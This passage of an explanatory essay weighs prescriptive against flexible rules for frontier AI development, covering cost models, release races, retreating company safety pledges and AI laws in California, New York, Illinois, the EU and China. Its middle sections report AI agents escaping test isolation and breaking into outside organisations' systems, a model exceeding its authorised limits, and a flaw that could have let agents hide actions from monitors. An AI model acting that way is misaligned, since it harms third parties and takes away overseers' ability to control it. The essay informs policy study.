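# Governing the Development of Advanced AI: Prescriptive Rules, Their Risks and Who Should Decide

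## What makes a rule about AI development prescriptive?

Governments regulate the development of advanced AI by placing legal duties on the companies that build it. Lawmakers can give companies exact instructions, or set a goal and let them decide how to meet it. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have had to choose between these approaches since 2023, and even people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about which to use. Exact instructions are easier to enforce, but they can hold a whole industry to a practice that turns out to be wrong.

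The companies in question are frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier AI. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow system such as AlphaFold does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Toner and Fist, 2023), an account of workshops that two US think tanks held that summer, explains that some proposals instead apply "frontier" to any model above a certain level of risk. A model would then keep the label long after the field had overtaken it. Toner and Fist preferred the definition that moves with the most advanced systems, because governments know least about what the newest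 models can do.

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) this takes. Lawmakers often use it as a first test of which models a law covers because companies can measure it easily and, for a given type of model, it correlates strongly with capability.

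Rules on development cover how a company trains and tests a model, how its own staff use it and how it guards against theft. Rules on release cover the terms on which outsiders get access, whether as paying customers or by downloading the weights. Rules on use bind those who put the model to work, such as a hospital that uses an AI system to read scans. According to *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of early intervention argue that action at training and release can reduce the risks of later uses. Some dangers also exist without any release, since a thief can copy an unreleased model.

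Acting early has a drawback, though. A hospital can tell that a rule for hospitals applies to it, but a company about to start training may not know whether its model will have the capabilities a rule covers. Schuett and colleagues point out that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense for a duty that applies before training to depend on what the finished model can do.

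### Four ways to write one duty

A legislature that wants safe motorways can forbid anyone to drive faster than 70 miles per hour, or it can require everyone to drive at a reasonable speed. Schuett and colleagues use these examples to illustrate a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles. Performance-based and management-based duties lie between. Some scholars treat these two terms as other names for principle-based regulation, while others think the differences are substantive. The differences matter a great deal to the person who has to inspect a company, and the theft of model weights is a good example. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model for a fraction of what it cost to train and can get round its protections.

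A prescriptive rule is a duty for which the lawmaker chooses the method or step. It might require a developer to encrypt its model's weights, store them only on machines with no connection to the public internet, and let nobody copy them without the approval of two named employees. To write such a rule, the regulator must know in advance which measures stop which thieves. Compliance is easy to inspect, because the inspector only has to check the machines, the access log and the list of names. But if thieves get in through a supplier's software, which the rule didn't mention, the developer has broken no law, the public has to live with a stolen model, and the blame belongs to the regulator who chose the measures. The developer must also pay for any required measure that does no good.

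A performance-based rule sets a measured result and accepts any method that achieves it. For example, the developer might have to show that a team of professional attackers, with a set budget and three months to work, cannot copy the model's weights. The regulator doesn't need an opinion about encryption, but it does need a test that stands in for real thieves and a pass mark against which an inspector can check the result. Regulators also use crash tests to hold car makers to safety objectives, but a laboratory collision imitates a road collision fairly well, and certainly better than a three-month exercise imitates an attack by a foreign intelligence service. The regulator can't rely on counting thefts instead, because they are rare and a good thief leaves no trace. A developer that chose a poor method fails the test and has to pay for another attempt, but the public bears the risk if the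 test itself is poor.

A management-based rule requires a company to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling a risk. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) is the standard analysis of this approach and draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. For model weights, the developer would have to list the ways someone could steal them, plan against each, carry out the plan, keep records, and revise the plan every year and after every incident. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described the effect as a shift of discretion from the regulator to the firm. The regulator no longer has to know the right measures, but it still has to recognise a competent plan, which is difficult. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that regulators have to step in at several stages of a firm's work and that nobody can say quite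 what "good management" is. An inspector who compares the plan with the practice may end up certifying that a company has faithfully followed a bad plan. If the developer overlooked a way to steal the weights, the developer and the public share the loss, and there may be no offence to punish unless the regulator had the power to reject the plan.

A principle states a broad aim, such as that the developer must take reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights. A legislator can write this knowing almost nothing about computer security, but an official or a judge will later need that knowledge to decide whether a particular company was careful enough, given what it knew, what its rivals did and what better precautions would have cost. Until then, the developer bears the risk of misjudging what the principle requires. Schuett and colleagues note that firms respond by doing too much or too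 little, depending on their appetite for risk. If the weights are stolen, the public bears any damage beyond what the firm can pay, and a court judgment cannot undo the theft.

One statute can contain all four kinds of requirement, such as reasonable care in general, a written plan, an annual break-in test and encryption. Schuett and colleagues therefore measure the specificity of each requirement separately, and "prescriptive" is best used to describe a single requirement rather than a whole statute.

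Model theft is also relatively well suited to prescriptive rules. Toner and Fist judged security against it perhaps the closest to ready for regulation among the more demanding requirements discussed at their workshops, because standards from other kinds of software carry over. They named the Secure Software Development Framework for writing code, Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts for checking what goes into it, ISO 27001 for information security and CMMC for cybersecurity. Schuett and colleagues were a little more cautious and put security in the middle of their spectrum. National security specialists know a great deal about determined thieves, some of it secret, but the field was still unsure which AI-specific attacks would work. Schuett and colleagues also found in 2024 that best practices did not yet exist for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a regulator competent to prescribe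 encryption could still be incompetent to prescribe those tests.

### Detail, severity, timing and force

In political argument "prescriptive" often means little more than "heavy-handed", and this runs together properties that can vary separately.

A rule's strictness depends on how much it forbids or how heavy a burden it imposes. A ban on training any model above a certain amount of compute can be written in one sentence, but it could put a company out of business. Twenty pages of instructions on the layout of an annual report might take an afternoon to follow. Principles can also be strict, since a duty to make theft impossible would let developers choose any method, but no developer could meet it.

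How detailed a rule is also doesn't depend on when authorities enforce it. They can act before harm occurs, for instance by requiring a licence, or afterwards, through fines and lawsuits. A licensing office may apply a vague standard, asking only whether a model is "safe enough", while a court may apply a detailed one, asking after a theft whether the company had encrypted the weights as the rule required.

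A rule's legal force is also separate from its level of detail. A voluntary technical standard can set out hundreds of steps without binding anyone, while an act of parliament that requires only "reasonable care" binds every company within its scope. Schuett and colleagues deliberately leave bindingness out of their measure of specificity. They distinguish legislation, agency regulations, and voluntary standards from standards bodies, and observe that the lower levels typically hold more of the detail. A legislature can, however, make a detailed standard compulsory. So a company that attacks a bill as too prescriptive may actually object to its cost or its legal force, and a lawmaker could address either objection without changing the level of detail.

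### What precision costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic treatment of the choice between the two, defines a law as a rule if the lawmaker settles its content before people act, and as a standard if a court or official settles it afterwards. (A standard in this sense is close to a principle and is unrelated to technical standards such as ISO 27001.) A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), treats how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour and when that detail is settled as separate questions. Kaplow's definition of a rule therefore covers more than prescriptive rules. For example, a pass mark for a break-in test would count as a rule if it were fixed in advance.

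Somebody always has to work out what the law requires. With a rule the lawmaker does most of that work once, at the start. With a standard each company does it when deciding how to act, and the court does it again when judging. A rule thus costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply, and which is cheaper overall depends on how often people have to apply it. If W is the cost of writing and A the cost of each application, the rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds

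(W of the rule − W of the standard) ÷ (A of the standard − A of the rule).

Take some invented figures for the protection of model weights. A detailed rule costs $5 million to write, with all the expert work and consultation, and $20,000 each time someone applies it. A duty of reasonable care costs $500,000 to write and $200,000 to apply, because every application needs lawyers and security experts. The break-even point is $4.5 million ÷ $180,000, or 25 applications. Five developers that each face the question twice a year take two and a half years to get there. Five hundred developers would take nine days. If practice changes so fast that the regulator must rewrite the rule every year, while "reasonable care" can stay as it is, the totals over four years look like this:

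| Industry over four years | Applications | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, stable practice | 40 | $5.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 5 developers, rule rewritten yearly | 40 | $20.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 500 developers, rule rewritten yearly | 4,000 | $100 million | $800.5 million |

Frontier AI most resembles the middle row. It has few developers and their practices change quickly, so on legal costs alone it is a poor candidate for detailed rules. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) also call fixed rules unrealistic for AI and favour management-based ones. One of their reasons, according to the Society for Risk Analysis in *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is so varied. This is a stronger argument for AI as a whole, which ranges from hiring software to driverless cars, than for a handful of companies that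 train broadly similar models in similar ways. For those companies, the speed of change is a better reason to avoid fixed rules.

But legal costs are small beside the harm at stake. Suppose a stolen model would do $1 billion of damage. In the middle row, the rule costs $12.3 million more than the standard, and it would make up the difference if it cut the chance of a theft over the four years by about 1.2 percentage points. Kaplow's argument suggests it might, since companies are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires than when its content is decided only after they have acted. This holds only if the regulator has chosen the right measures. If the rule makes companies spend their effort on the wrong ones, and the chance of a theft rises by the same amount, the expected damage grows by about $12.3 million on top of the extra legal costs.

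A small industry also creates a problem for standards. Courts clarify "reasonable care" one case at a time, and five companies may produce so few cases that the phrase is still vague when industry practice changes again. But a regulator overseeing only five companies can get to know each of them and issue guidance before anything goes wrong. That guidance gives a standard some of the clarity of a rule without a new statute.

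For an industry like this, the cost of drafting matters much less than who knows how to prevent the harm. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers have most of this knowledge for now, and would begin mostly with principles and tighten them later. They also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, so they want regulators and outside parties to watch closely how companies apply the principles.

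## Why not leave safety to the developers?

Developers may know more than anyone else about how to make their models safe, but their incentives can differ from the public interest. A developer doesn't bear all the harm its models may do, and if it slows down to be careful, it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

### Two companies and a delay

Suppose two companies have each trained a model and can either release it now or wait six months to finish its safeguards. All the figures here are invented. The market is worth $20 billion, and the companies share it equally if they make the same choice. If only one waits, it gets $4 billion and the other gets $16 billion. Waiting costs a company $1 billion in extra work. Each early release has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The company could pay for only $40 billion of that damage,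 so its own expected loss is $2 billion and outsiders bear the other $8 billion.

| Choices | Company A earns | Company B earns | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $9 billion | $9 billion | $0 |
| A waits, B releases | $3 billion | $14 billion | $8 billion |
| A releases, B waits | $14 billion | $3 billion | $8 billion |
| Both release | $8 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |

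Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. If its rival waits, a company earns $14 billion by releasing instead of $9 billion by waiting, and if its rival releases, it earns $8 billion by releasing instead of $3 billion by waiting. So both release, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders, who had no say, lose far more than either company.

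A company with no competitor would wait, since $1 billion of work saves it $2 billion. But it would refuse a precaution that cost $3 billion, even if it prevented $10 billion of expected damage. If the companies had to pay for all the damage, neither would release early. Even a company that was the only one to do so would net $6 billion, compared with $9 billion for waiting. In this example, competition is dangerous only because outsiders bear most of the risk, and a court can't shift that risk back to a company that can't pay.

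Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to preparation for AI emergencies. The benefits of preparation spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps spare capacity, so each company has a reason to leave it to others. Mengesha also cites experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When the players don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate. AI developers also don't know how capable a model has to be before it becomes too dangerous.

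People inside the companies describe their position similarly. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. That belief is also convenient for the companies. Unlike the companies in the example, real ones compete year after year, so one can show restraint and see whether the others follow.

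### What became of the promises

Anthropic tried this in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework (a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models). If a model reached a certain level of capability, for instance in biology, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards and would pause development if it didn't have them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it could put this set of safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

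Later promises have fared worse. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its safety commitments. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* doesn't list the commitments or name the three companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the obvious candidates.

Most of the evidence against leaving safety to Anthropic comes from Anthropic itself. On February 24, 2026, it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that the federal government had made little progress on safety and that one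 company couldn't achieve the strongest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable attackers. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In the two-company example, outsiders' expected loss falls from $16 billion to $8 billion when one company waits. For the pause to leave them worse off, the other company's chance of a disaster would have to more than double, from 5% to over 10%, because its careful rival had fallen behind. That might happen if the careful company's research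 had been making everyone's models safer, and Anthropic says that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do such research. But Anthropic also says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protections. They never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced the company to stop. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

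Anthropic kept its safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

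Under its old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy set a much higher threshold and removed the duty to make the case. Anthropic was still studying the problem, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but it had removed a requirement that its next models might well have triggered.

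OpenAI made its change earlier, in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model that it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised Preparedness Framework allowed the release of "high" risk models with suitable protections, and that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder described a narrower provision on rivals, under which OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. A promise about safeguards may be more useful than a risk limit that no advanced model could meet. But the provision on rivals allows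 OpenAI to loosen its own rules when another company is careless.

In 2023, OpenAI also pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research into controlling superintelligent AI. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether such a promise has been kept. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that it is hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and that the same work can serve both purposes.

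The charge against Google DeepMind rests on the judgement of outside reviewers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The institute urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and found it unclear who inside the company could halt a release against the wishes of its executives. It also credited the company with extending its framework to cover manipulation and models that only its own staff use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) rightly qualifies the grades by noting that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. ARI's charge therefore stands for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose changes are on record, and is plausible but less well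 supported for Google DeepMind.

### Tests that reached other people's computers

Outsiders have already borne some of the risk of developers' internal work. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill. Hugging Face detected, contained and announced the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then traced the attack to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, of which about 700 joined the attack.

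On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and by late October had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the incidents OpenAI reported may have been minor.

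Customers' choices did not protect these organisations, because the incidents happened while the developers were testing their models. OpenAI's expertise also had gaps. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

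### Pauses that no law required

OpenAI then slowed some of its work, which the prisoner's dilemma would not lead anyone to expect. On August 18, it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run. It had strengthened the isolation of its research systems, at "great cost" and with delays to its research, and had expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again.

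OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1, but did not disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

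Developers will sometimes give up time and money for safety, even when rivals could use the delay to catch up. The most likely explanation is that the incidents made carelessness riskier for the companies themselves. A model that escapes from a test can damage its developer's own network, and members of Congress from both parties were already proposing bills in response to the Hugging Face attack, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A danger that has not yet caused a visible accident puts no such pressure on a company. The training pauses also lasted only weeks, so they are little evidence of whether a company would pause for a year.

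The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI did let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine its internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The two groups found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the groups had not verified the fixes.

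### A promise to the White House

In September the heads of several leading companies called for slower development across the whole industry, so that no company would have to slow down alone. President Trump dismissed the idea. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law and faces no penalty under it, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

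A company might still hesitate to embarrass the administration. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. But the department relied on export controls, which it can use whether or not a company has kept its promises and doesn't have to use when a company breaks them.

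An external audit would at least let someone outside the company see what goes on inside, but its value depends on who controls the standard. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review, but the review covers only whether the company has followed its own procedures, and the board can change the policy after consulting the company's oversight trust. A reviewer could therefore have approved every step of the February rewrite. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain and withdrew its pledge to pause when it concluded that it could not keep that pledge alone. The people the pledge was meant to protect had no right to hold the company to it.

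## What do current laws and bills require of developers?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027, and members of Congress are working on federal versions. All of them leave the choice of safety measures mainly to the developer. California adopted this approach after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill, which critics had called too prescriptive.

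### The bill California rejected

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to do several things before training began. They had to protect the model with reasonable security, including against sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut down the model and any copies under their control. They also had to write a safety and security protocol, with tests for "critical harm" such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

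Before release, the developer would have to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, a private auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

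If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

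Most of these duties were management-based, backed by a general principle of reasonable care. The developer chose its own tests and safeguards, and a court would consider, among other things, whether its protocol was worse than those of comparable companies. The checks on cloud customers were closest to prescriptive rules, because the bill listed the information to collect, down to the customer's internet addresses. The bill also required a shutdown capability but let the developer decide how to provide it.

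Anthropic objected to an earlier version of the bill, under which a new state agency would write safety guidance and the state could sue over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to drop this "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement". It argued that safety practices were still being researched and that the state could be wrong about which ones worked. It said its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and applying it to a product for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. It also argued that a company could not describe every test in repeatable detail before a training run that might last months.

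Anthropic proposed that each company design and publish its own protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only against companies that failed to publish or follow their protocols, or that lied about them, unless a catastrophe was imminent. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

The phrase "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" combines two complaints: that the rules were too detailed and that the state could enforce them before any harm occurred. The second was more important. A state that sues only after a catastrophe doesn't have to judge safety plans in advance, but the company may be unable to pay for the damage. Anthropic acknowledged in the letter that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

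Legislators then removed the new agency from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurs. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Anthropic still worried that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm, and that a state agency could issue binding rules for auditors. It also thought prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

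In that second letter, Anthropic called the required protocols "flexible policies" and noted that companies could decide the details. A year later, when it endorsed SB 1047's successor, Anthropic (2025) complained of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." Its August 2024 description fits the final text of SB 1047 better.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted a law that was better grounded in evidence and could keep pace with the technology. These reasons had little to do with how detailed the bill's duties were.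 But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### What California requires instead

Newsom then assembled a working group of academics and other experts, whose report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this emphasis may have encouraged Wiener to try again. Newsom signed the result, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 1047, it focuses on large models from large companies, but it differs mainly in what it requires those companies to do.

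The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds to them, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

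SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. It resembles Anthropic's July 2024 proposal but leaves out the new liability for catastrophes, which was supposed to give companies a reason to write good protocols. Without it, the incentive has to come mostly from publicity, employees who speak up and whatever liability existing law imposes.

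SB 1047 and SB 53 treat the theft of model weights differently. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection, and a court could have found a company's security inadequate. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security practices and follow them. If a company described weak practices honestly and followed them, the Attorney General would have little to sue over. A company that promises more than it delivers risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises modest.

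Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic removed a pledge to pause from its own policy in February 2026. A developer that removed such a pledge from its framework would have to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but California could not reject it.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In 2024, Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.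 A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to California. The agents escaped their restrictions, but no deaths or injuries are known, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

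### New York adds a regulator, Illinois an auditor

Governor Kathy Hochul's objection to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was almost the opposite of Anthropic's objection to SB 1047. When she signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to replace much of the text with California's, and Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026.

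Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls California's and New York's requirements for frameworks identical. Both cover the same ten subjects, but California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official would therefore have a somewhat better case against a vague framework. New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has, but it kept California's narrow definition of an incident.

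New York's larger addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the department can make rules and charge developers fees, and that the final law omits a proposed audit duty. Those rules could add detail to New York's requirements without another vote in the legislature. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

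Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the law's significant step beyond California and New York. The audits don't start until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers must also publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law's fines match New York's.

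An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely means following its own framework. The audit should catch a company that neglects its framework, but it may not help if the framework itself is poor.

### Europe's code and China's numbers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires all developers of general-purpose models to, among other things, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Both sets of duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

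Parts of the Act use words such as "adequate" that make them read like principles. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, makes those parts more specific. A company that signs the code agrees to write a safety framework, set the risk levels at which it will act, and report to the Commission's AI Office on why each model's risks are acceptable. In many cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. The deadline for an initial incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, the deadline is five days, even if no one is injured.

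Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way, and a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets them. The code is more detailed than the American state laws, and the AI Office can demand information and question a company's reasoning. But the code is still mainly management-based, because it initially leaves most decisions about tests, safeguards and acceptable risk to the developer.

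China's standard for generative AI is far more prescriptive. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003), which covers services offered to the public. A provider should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. It should maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors put 1,000 of those questions to the model, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer.

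A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded this document in November 2025 and appears to keep the same kind of numerical tests. Compliance with this recommended standard is formally voluntary but hard to avoid, because providers of many public services must register with the internet regulator before launch, and officials use the standard to judge their security assessments.

The 90% pass mark is performance-based, since a provider can reach it by any method, while the keyword list is prescriptive, because a provider whose filter worked better without one would still be expected to maintain it. The standard mostly covers forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so it is a poor guide to rules on catastrophic risk. A chatbot can pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or inaccurate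 but would not be if they explained how to make a biological weapon.

### Proposals for Congress

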